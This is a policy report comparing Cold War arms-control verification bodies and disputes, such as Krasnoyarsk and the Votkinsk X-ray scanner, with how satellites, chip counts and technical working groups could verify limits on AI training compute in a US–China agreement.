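The phrase "national technical means" was deliberately vague. The United States did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from orbit until 1978. But the ABM Treaty had already given such surveillance legal protection, and Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit it with setting that precedent. Article XII (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) required each side to use its technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". This allowed satellites in orbit but not spy planes in Soviet airspace. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's surveillance or deliberately hide things from it.

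These rules required fairly little of either government. Each had to leave in view what was already visible from outside, but didn't have to show the other anything more. The Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, had the same rules. Both agreements also exempted current construction practices, and the Americans relied on the Interim Agreement's exemption to defend their silo shelters.

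*SALT II* (1979) kept the exemption and defined deliberate concealment as measures taken to hinder verification. It applied the ban to missile tests as well as deployed weapons, and specifically named attempts to hide which missile went with which launcher.

They also dealt with telemetry, the signals a missile sends during a test flight. Each side's listening posts recorded the other's telemetry, which helped analysts work out a missile's weight and payload. Both mattered to the treaty's limits. Under SALT II, either side could encrypt its telemetry unless doing so "impedes verification of compliance". A country could therefore scramble data on a warhead's fuse, for example, but not the readings that showed how much the missile could lift.

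This rule was hard to apply because the country doing the encrypting decided what the other side needed. To object, American officials would have had to say which encrypted signals mattered, which would have revealed how they used the rest. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Reagan cited encryption among his reasons for abandoning SALT II's limits in 1986, although the treaty had never entered into force. START I later resolved most of this dispute by banning almost all encryption of test telemetry.

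### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Article VI of the ABM Treaty let each side build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar further inland could also help guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so a country that already had them could deploy a nationwide missile defence much faster. In July 1983 American intelligence detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, roughly 750 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and facing north-east across Siberia.

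According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, General Richard Ellis, the US commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. This was shrewd, because one of the treaty's agreed statements, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, exempted space-tracking radars from a limit on the power of large radars. Satellites could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not how its operators would use it. American officials concluded in a secret 1984 report, which the newspaper obtained, that the radar could not track space launches.

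Most earlier American complaints had concerned grey areas of the treaty, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), and the two sides had dealt with them by writing agreed statements. New wording could not settle the Krasnoyarsk complaint, because the Americans wanted the radar pulled down. The dispute also became part of a larger one over the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences that Reagan had announced in March 1983. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, Krasnoyarsk strengthened the argument that Soviet violations left the United States no choice but to pursue the programme. A Soviet admission would have helped a programme that Moscow badly wanted to stop.

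Soviet officials were more candid among themselves. In a note of 24 December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Communist Party arms expert Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans disputed Moscow's numerous explanations about space. Another Soviet paper in the same archive, written before a summit, suggested that as a last resort Moscow could dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. The paper recommended leaving the other American accusations to the SCC, so by then Soviet officials were using the commission for lesser disputes.

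In September 1987 Moscow let three American congressmen tour the unfinished site, but the dispute was still unresolved when the treaty's five-yearly review ended in Geneva in August 1988. The U.S. government (1988) complained that by then it had been pressing the Soviets about the radar for more than five years, in the SCC and through other channels. Washington said new arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, it also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

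Soviet leaders looked for a way to give up the radar without admitting fault. They offered to turn it into a space research centre, stopped construction in October 1988 and handed the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Americans still insisted on demolition. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'", with Washington determined to get an admission that Moscow was determined not to make. American diplomats were more flexible in private. In the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, officials told Secretary of State George Shultz that the most plausible solution was for Moscow to dismantle the radar, salvage what it could for other uses, and join the United States in a statement on the ABM Treaty.

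In September 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally admitted to Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning, and said the builders had put it there for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk (2019)). The next month he publicly called it "an open violation", as Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He said the admission gave Moscow the "legal and moral right" to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England, which the Soviets also considered violations (Los Angeles Times (1989)).

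The most important evidence, the radar's position and direction, had been available since 1983. It persuaded prominent American supporters of arms control, including the former SALT negotiators Paul Warnke and Gerard Smith, so Moscow could not dismiss the charge as Reagan's invention. But the Soviet Union conceded only when Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons and the Americans would not conclude one while the radar stood. The dispute over the III-X silos had been easier to resolve because the Soviet explanation was consistent with what American intelligence later found. The Soviet explanation for Krasnoyarsk was false, and the SCC could not make Moscow correct it.

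### What satellites show of a data centre

A large AI data centre is also hard to hide. Almost all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, uses this equipment to estimate a site's capacity. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish data centres from warehouses. They then count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans where they can, and estimate how much heat the units could remove. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit for the site gave almost exactly the same capacity.

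In less certain cases, Epoch's estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference figure, although it had adjusted its model using some of the same data. It thinks each estimate of the power available to computing equipment has about an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooler for another.

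The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to 170 MW of computing equipment in August 2026. Colour distortions in the image showed fans turning on one building, and cars stood outside, so analysts concluded that it was running by May 2026. Epoch estimates that the campus has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

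Images can also contradict an owner's claims. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, Epoch published an image suggesting that it had only 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found other mismatches between company announcements and the activity visible at sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates. The companies in these cases had reason to exaggerate their capacity, whereas a government hiding a breach would understate it, but comparing claims with images would expose either.

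Undetected sites are a bigger problem than badly measured ones. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts, but they would also have trouble knowing how much they had missed.

### Chip sales, informants and released models

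Sales records give a separate total to compare with the satellite count. Epoch used company accounts and analysts' estimates to calculate that the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If a country had bought far more chips than its known data centres could hold, its rival would have reason to look for other buildings. The comparison is less reliable for smuggled chips and for Chinese-made chips whose makers publish no sales figures.

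Informants can reveal things that neither method can. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discusses his company's computing equipment and Huawei's AI systems. A satellite could not have provided that information. But a leak can be false or out of date, and a commissioner who repeats an informant's details in a meeting may help the other side identify the informant.

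A released model is evidence too. Foreign experts can test what it does and, if the developer publishes the weights, count them. The number of weights and the amount of training text together give a rough estimate of the compute used, as they did for Llama 3. If a developer that had declared little compute released a very capable model, it would be reasonable to ask how the model was trained, although a better training method might truthfully explain the result.

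### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose American satellites find a Chinese site with 300 MW of computing equipment, and the agreement limits any one training run to 10²⁷ FLOP. A simple estimate of how long the site would need to reach the limit depends on four assumptions:

- the 300 MW excludes power for cooling
- each AI chip uses 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server and network
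- each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed at 16-bit precision
- every chip works on the same run without stopping

The calculation is then:

chips = 300,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 214,000

site speed = 214,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

time = 10²⁷ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 11.7 million seconds, or about 135 days

Each row of the table changes one assumption.

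| Change to the estimate | Days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 135 |
| The 300 MW turns out to include cooling | 176 |
| The true power is lower by a factor of 1.4 | 189 |
| The true power is higher by a factor of 1.4 | 96 |
| The chips reach 30 per cent of their top speed | 180 |
| The run uses 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 68 |
| The site has newer Nvidia chips (2.1 kW, 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second) | 81 |
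| The site has Huawei chips like those at Horinger | 202 |
| Half the chips are doing other work | 270 |

The cooling row assumes that a site's total power is about 1.3 times what its computing equipment needs, a typical ratio given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The Huawei row reflects Huawei's lower efficiency. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 199,000 H100-equivalents for 237 MW at that site, or about 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt as Huawei gets at Horinger.

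The changes can also combine. With newer Nvidia chips and 8-bit arithmetic, the run would take about 40 days. With Huawei chips and half of them busy elsewhere, it would take more than 13 months. An analyst who knows only the site's power can only narrow the run time to a tenfold range, which is too wide to prove a breach but useful for deciding which sites to ask about. Under the original assumptions, the run would take 11 years at a 10 MW site.

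Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The 300 MW site could reach that limit in a little over three hours. A developer willing to wait 100 days would need only about 290 chips, which would draw 400 kW and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 40 MW over 100 days. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones are harder to recognise.

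### What remains invisible from outside

Satellite images cannot show what a known site is computing, because the fans run whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also cannot show who is using the chips, since AI companies often rent them from cloud providers under secret contracts. Analysts may also have to guess how many chips are installed. To forecast Horinger's growth, Epoch had to assume that about 76 per cent of the server racks would be full, using a reported figure for the wider area.

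AI development is harder to observe when developers rent chips abroad. If a Chinese developer trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, American satellites can photograph the building but cannot show that a Chinese company is using it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require chip and cloud companies to check who their customers are. Satellites also cannot detect better algorithms, because a method that halves the compute a model needs does not change the building's cooling equipment.

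Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. Epoch's work has since answered much of the objection about power, but less of the one about chips, because Epoch usually has to infer the type from what the site's owner has bought.

This work would probably be easier for China than for the United States. American companies file building and air-quality permits that often list every backup generator, and many local governments put them online. Analysts studying a Chinese site have fewer such documents and must rely more on the pictures.

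### What could a ban on concealment cover?

Data centre owners encrypt data, restrict entry and keep customers' names confidential for good reasons, including to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights. A general ban on concealment would forbid these ordinary security measures, or forbid very little if it exempted them. SALT II's telemetry rule would not transfer well either, because a missile on a test flight broadcasts its data through open air, while a data centre's traffic runs through cables that a foreign government has no right to tap.

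SALT II's ban on shelters over missile silos is a better model because it specifies what is banned and where. An AI agreement could include similar bans without exposing any model's weights. It could forbid covers over the cooling equipment, generators and substations of any site above 50 MW if they impede verification. It could also ban using dummy equipment to mislead observers, jamming satellites, and pressing commercial firms to withhold their images.

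New designs would still cause disputes. Suppose a Chinese company moves its cooling equipment indoors to save water. SALT II had the SCC consider "unintended impeding" of verification, and a similar clause would let the American commissioner ask about the building without alleging bad faith. The company could keep its design if Beijing supplied the missing information another way, such as through a sealed power meter. Amazon's standard buildings already have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. An exemption for existing practices like this would need a dated record of them, since the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on whether the larger Minuteman shelters counted as current practice.

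The agreement would also have to specify which kinds of monitoring it protects. The 1972 wording covers satellites, but not hacking into a data centre or bribing a technician. Both governments would no doubt continue to do such things, and their commissioners would have to be careful about using the results. This is easier than it was in the 1970s because a commissioner can show a commercial satellite photograph in Geneva without revealing what the government's own satellites can see. These photographs cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

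## What would technical working groups do?

An American commissioner can present a satellite photograph of a Chinese data centre, but engineers have to estimate how many chips the fans on its roof could cool. The arms control commissioners relied on specialists in the same way. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the SVC's rules let its members form working groups of advisers and experts to deal with particular questions. Much of what the commissions signed was technical, such as procedures for destroying a silo or weighing a missile.

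### How to scrap a silo

After the SCC wrote its own regulations, its first priority was to agree on how each side would dismantle weapons, according to *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*. The work took three sessions, from May 1973 to June 1974. The Interim Agreement let a country put more missiles on new submarines if it scrapped older launchers, so the two sides had to decide what counted as scrapped.

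The secret text, preserved in *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission*, began with general tests. A dismantled launcher had to be unusable, restoring it had to take about as long as building a new one, and the other side's satellites had to be able to detect the work. The drafters then turned these tests into instructions for demolition crews. At a silo, the crew had to remove the doors, door rails, exhaust ducts and launch tube, then leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. At an open-air launch pad, they had to wreck an area at least 20 metres across.

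The deadline for finishing ran from the start of the new submarine's sea trials, which the text defined as the day the submarine first moved under its own power outside its harbour. The other side had some chance of seeing this by satellite.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* takes the same approach to an unfinished American missile defence site at Malmstrom, Montana. Workers had to cut the steel reinforcing rods off the radar buildings and leave half-built walls uncovered for six months. A later SCC text, the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statement Regarding Section III, Paragraph 5 of the Procedures*, gave each side a year to dismantle a radar it was replacing.

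When on-site inspections began, the experts turned to measurement. The JCIC and the BCC agreed on procedures such as confirming the size of a submarine missile's first stage and demonstrating telemetry equipment. The SVC's 1989 memorandum, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, is especially detailed. Inspectors measured each dimension at least twice and continued until two results were within 1 per cent of each other. A missile passed if the result was within 3 per cent of the declared figure. Because the tolerance was in writing, the parties did not have to argue in Geneva about small discrepancies.

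### X-rays at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile, but the Soviet plant at Votkinsk could keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a closely related design. Missiles left the plant by rail in closed canisters, so the American inspectors at the gate needed a way to tell which type was inside. Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging devices for this purpose, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans built a large X-ray machine called CargoScan.

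The Soviets did not want an X-ray to reveal how they built the SS-25, so the 1989 memorandum limited what the machine could show. The picture covered about 3.4 metres of the missile's length around the second stage. It showed only the top and bottom edges, leaving out a band 1.39 metres wide down the middle. Inspectors could work out the stage's length and diameter from those edges. The Soviets could shield everything else and put radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone. If the picture showed too much, the inspectors had to erase it and start again.

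The memorandum also set rules for breakdowns of the machine. If the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the missile could leave without a scan, unless the Soviets had caused the fault, in which case the missile had to wait. Neither side could therefore gain much from a breakdown.

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviets disagreed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety arrangements. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they mainly feared the machine might photograph more of the missile than was needed to measure it. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about what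 X-rays would do to the solid fuel.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The Americans asked to scan it and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park it in the Americans' inspection building, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. The plant's fines for late delivery had reached $27,000. On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the missile was leaving. The American commander protested and had the canister opened, which the treaty also allowed. The missile had three stages, unlike the two-stage SS-20, and appeared to be an SS-25. It left without a scan, as did two more missiles.

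Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and each government sent a small team of experts. George Look, who represented the defence secretary on the SVC, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin, from the Soviet defence industry, led the Soviets. The teams spent five days at Votkinsk with the American site commander and an official from the responsible Soviet ministry. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the memorandum allowed. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles. Lifflander says the Americans classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

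### Why the experts could agree

The memorandum had already settled the hardest question, how much of the missile the Americans could see. The experts only had to make one machine, which they had in front of them, match a text that both governments had signed. Both sides could also get what they wanted, because the Americans needed two measurements and the Soviets needed to hide the rest of the missile. Opening the canister had meanwhile given the Americans decent evidence about the first missile, so they could spend a few weeks on the problem.

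The experts deserve only part of the credit for the solution, because the leaders wanted one. Both governments expected to sign a strategic arms treaty that year, and the Los Angeles Times thought Baker had intervened because critics would use the dispute against the treaty. A week of expert talks would not have settled the Krasnoyarsk dispute, because Moscow knew its explanation was false.

The experts' authority had clear limits. The teams at Votkinsk were there to investigate and make recommendations to their governments. Under the memorandum, the people at the gate could try a different procedure that achieved the same result, but only until the SVC had agreed on it. If inspectors and hosts disagreed about whether a piece of equipment was allowed, it stayed behind. Both team leaders wrote down their views, and each sent both versions home.

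The SCC's commissioners also had limited authority. In June 1974 they could adjust two words of a paragraph on which shipyards could dismantle submarines, but the paragraph itself had to come from Moscow. A Soviet delegate telephoned Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner, with the Soviet government's wording at half past ten on the night of 18 June. Graybeal added the words "or destruction" and checked that Soviet "plants" were the same as American "shipyards". Interpreters and junior officers then matched the English and Russian texts, and the commissioners initialled them between two and three in the morning, in time for a summit in Moscow.

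### Four groups for AI

The group measuring compute could follow a good precedent from nuclear testing. A 1974 treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each side let the other's experts measure a test at its own site. The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2020) describes how the Americans buried a cable near the Soviet device and calculated the size of the blast from how quickly it crushed the cable. The experts used the results to work out further verification measures, and the United States ratified the treaty in December 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly train the same small published model in both countries while each side measured the other's run.

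They would then have to decide whether a run's total includes the computation a model uses to generate practice answers, which developers grade and use for further training. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on text and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to generate practice answers. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the run complies if only the training on text counts, but exceeds the limit by 10 per cent if both count.

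A second group would write tests for dangerous capabilities. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from a Washington think tank, recommended starting with testing standards because they mostly concern civilian uses and would allow franker talks. The group's concrete question would be how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts will probably fail if testers try once. If they try 50 times, the chance of at least one success is

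1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

so the same model would pass one country's safety test and almost certainly fail the other's.

Experts would sort incidents into classes, set a reporting deadline for each, and decide when that deadline starts to run. OpenAI spent weeks "validating" the Medicare intrusion, and if the deadline ran from the end of a company's own investigation, the company could take as long as it liked to report. Following the SCC's sea-trials rule, the experts could count from an event whose date someone else can check, such as the first entry about a suspected intrusion in the company's security log.

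The group checking chips would have to decide how far the inspectors' count could differ from the declared number, since chips fail and owners replace them. The INF tolerance of 3 per cent would allow about 6,400 chips to go unaccounted for at a site with 214,000. At the speed assumed earlier for the 300 MW site, those chips could do about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is 2 per cent of a 10²⁷ FLOP limit but 22 times the limit that MIRI proposes, so the governments would have to choose a limit before the group could choose a tolerance.

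### Who would sit in them?

Four groups of six would need only 24 experts from each country. Both countries have that many, but few of them work in offices that can make commitments for their government. In mid-2026 Asia Society called this the "expertise-authority gap" and found that in both countries, the people who know how to evaluate models are often not the ones with power over policy. Neither government had an evaluator of frontier AI with clear authority at the time.

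The strongest American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Asia Society describes it as the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but those agreements are voluntary, and it can't block a model's release. Its political position has also been weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

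CAISI might also be an awkward partner for Beijing. Asia Society says CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are sometimes politicised, and the Commerce Department also runs export controls, so Beijing would probably not want CAISI's staff counting Chinese chips. The Energy Department would be a better source of experts for the chip group. Its nuclear security agency could also help with testing, because it has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024.

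China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks launched in February 2025. It does not test models itself, but several members do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would complicate its participation. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also issued an official list of AI risks, with grades of severity, that the groups on testing and incidents could use as a starting text.

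Asia Society wrote that American officials had so far barely engaged with these Chinese experts. It also warned that China's foreign and commerce ministries can join the talks but lack the authority to align the security and industrial agencies.

The SCC suggests that a government can get around this without building a new agency. In April 1974 the president approved one set of instructions on dismantling weapons for Graybeal's delegation. According to the CIA's *National Security Decision Memorandum 252* (1974), the instructions also went to the Defense Department, the State Department and the arms control agency. An AI commissioner could borrow testers from CAISI and engineers from the national laboratories and carry instructions that the president had approved. In Beijing the instructions would probably have to come from the party leadership, since no single ministry could bind the others.

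### An undeclared data centre

Suppose the agreement limits training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP and requires each side to declare every site with more than 50 MW of AI computing equipment. American satellites find a six-hall Chinese campus with enough cooling for 300 MW, and China cannot show that the campus was on its sealed list. The agreement could set these time limits.

| Step | Time allowed | Ends by | Closest precedent |
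|---|---|---|---|
| First inquiry and written answer | 7 days | Day 7 | START I allowed seven days to answer an urgent concern |
| Expert exchange | 21 days | Day 28 | The Votkinsk experts needed five days together |
| Commissioners' consent and managed visit | 12 days | Day 40 | Short-notice INF inspections lasted up to 24 hours |
| Signed record of settlement or deadlock | 14 days | Day 54 | INF teams wrote and signed their reports on site |

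By the earlier estimate, a full campus would take 135 days to reach the training limit, so 54 days would usually be quick enough. That would be too slow if newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic cut the run to about 40 days, or if a run was already under way when satellites detected the site.

The American commissioner hands over a commercial photograph and asks what the campus is and why China has not declared it. By day 7 the Chinese commissioner has answered that a state telecoms company built all six halls but has put AI chips in only one, with 45 MW of equipment, so the site is below the threshold. Engineers can check this claim. At 1.4 kW per chip, 45 MW would power about 32,000 chips, while a full campus would hold about 214,000.

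The compute and chip groups then meet for up to three weeks. Infrared images show that four halls are cold, but the Americans point out that fans are turning on two. The Chinese engineers say the second hall stores customers' files on ordinary servers, and produce electricity bills showing that the whole campus draws 72 MW. After cooling, that leaves about 55 MW for equipment. The bills fit the Chinese account, but they would also fit a second hall full of AI chips, which would put the campus over the threshold. The experts cannot settle this from documents. They report in a joint note that four halls are idle and that they disagree about one, and they recommend visiting it.

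Only the commissioners can approve the visit. They could limit it to ten inspectors and 24 hours, the maximum for an INF team according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Under managed access, the inspectors open 20 racks of their choice. If one rack in five held AI chips, the chance of opening none of those racks would be only about 1 per cent.

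The weak point is the wait before the visit, because a determined owner could truck out ten megawatts of AI chips in a few nights. That is about 7,100 chips, or 900 servers with eight chips each. The agreement should therefore require the hosts to log every vehicle leaving the campus from the day of the first inquiry.

If the racks contain only storage, then by day 54 the commissioners sign a record of what the inspectors found. The record also commits China to declare the campus before the AI equipment there passes 50 MW. The experts might also suggest that both sides declare any site with enough cooling for 50 MW, whether or not it is full, so that they don't have the same argument over the next half-empty campus.

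Beijing might instead refuse the visit because the second hall has a military customer. The experts could propose a sealed power meter or a look from the doorway, but they could not require either. If Beijing still refused, the two team leaders would put both accounts in one document and send it to both capitals, as the INF inspectors did with disputed equipment. Washington would then have to decide whether one locked hall was worth a public accusation. It would at least know that the dispute concerned 10 MW of equipment rather than 300 MW, and that a campus with 55 MW of AI chips would need about two years to reach the training limit.

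## How could the rules keep up with AI?

At the end of that imagined dispute, the experts proposed a new rule requiring both sides to declare any site with enough cooling for 50 MW. If that change needed a new treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and the half-empty campus might be full before the vote. Arms control negotiators faced a similar but slower problem, and wrote clauses that let rules change without a new treaty. Those clauses worked well for inspection procedures. But none would have let a commission lower a limit on training compute on its own, and such a limit could need lowering every few months.

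### Lasers and Agreed Statement D

The 1972 ABM Treaty described a missile defence as interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which is what one consisted of at the time. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job. In Agreed Statement D, a text attached to the treaty, they agreed that if either side created defences "based on other physical principles", limits on them would be "subject to discussion". According to NTI's *ABM Treaty*, the two sides were obliged to hold that discussion in the SCC. Any limits they then agreed on would be amendments to the treaty.

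The statement left room for argument about what each side could do in the meantime. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty, under which the United States could develop and test laser defences in space. Supporters argued that the treaty defined missile defences by the components of 1972, so its ban on developing space-based systems did not cover newer technology. Opponents, including many former officials, replied that the ban covered all space-based systems, and that Statement D dealt with fixed land-based lasers, which neither side could deploy without amending the treaty. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993. The phrase "other physical principles" appeared again in a presidential statement on shorter-range missile defences (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

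START I's negotiators planned more carefully for the time before a new rule was agreed. If one side built a missile whose front section had a "fundamentally new design", the JCIC had to agree on how to count its warheads. Until it did, the missile counted as carrying the largest number it had carried in a flight test, so neither side could claim that it didn't count while the talks went on. Each side could introduce only two such designs.

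New START had no such interim rule in its main text. Article V of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* allowed a party to raise the matter in the BCC if it believed a "new kind" of strategic weapon was emerging. The US Senate (2010) narrowed that discussion in advance by recording its understanding that future long-range non-nuclear weapons outside the treaty's existing definitions would not count as new kinds.

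An AI agreement would need an interim rule for new training methods. For example, the experts might disagree about whether the computation used to generate practice answers counts towards a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. If all of it counts until the commissioners agree otherwise, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP has to wait, but if none of it counts, the developer can finish the run while they talk.

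### What the commissioners could change

Article XV of START I let the parties use the JCIC to agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". An article-by-article legal analysis, *START I*, explains that this covered changes to the treaty's conversion and elimination protocol that did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". In the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Satellite System Receivers*, the five governments used this power to bring satellite positioning equipment into inspections. Another agreement on the Defense Department's list changed the treaty's size criteria in connection with a new version of a Russian missile.

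New START made the same distinction more explicitly. Amendments had to go through ratification, but under Article XV the parties were to use the Bilateral Consultative Commission for changes to the treaty's protocol "that do not affect substantive rights or obligations". Each side declared its forces every six months, and one six-month period was due to end on 28 February 2018, but the treaty's limits took effect on 5 February. In October 2017 the commission moved the end of the period to 5 February, so that the declarations would show whether each side had met the limits on time. Two years earlier it had used the same clause to replace a sentence about when to hold the annual talks on telemetry.

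New START's clause did not allow changes to the limit of 1,550 warheads, because that limit was the treaty's main obligation. A limit on training compute would be just as substantive, even if the drafters put it in an annex. Under the same clause, an AI commission could change how inspectors count chips but not how many FLOP a developer may use. The commission could change the compute limit only if the governments gave it that power in the agreement itself.

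### How a compute limit ages

A developer who finds a better training method can get the same result with less compute. If the gain is the same every year, the calculation is

compute needed later = compute needed today ÷ (yearly gain)^years

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in compute efficiency at about three times a year. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

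Newer estimates go much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to restrict AI development, but the range includes the lower estimate. A sixfold yearly gain would be slightly above the 2024 interval and in the lower part of Barnett's range. The table shows how each rate would change the compute needed for a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column assumes a 100-day run on chips as fast as those in the earlier estimate for a 300 MW site.

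| Yearly gain | FLOP needed in six months | In one year | In two years | Chips needed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 8,900 |
| 3 times | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |

Today the same run would need about 29,000 chips. The rate could also change during the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify* points out that better algorithms come mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may be able to automate fairly early.

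Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. They can let it work on each question for longer, which uses more compute when the model runs but none in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in training limits, and warns that a limit on running models would also become outdated, because running them gets more efficient too. Developers can also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

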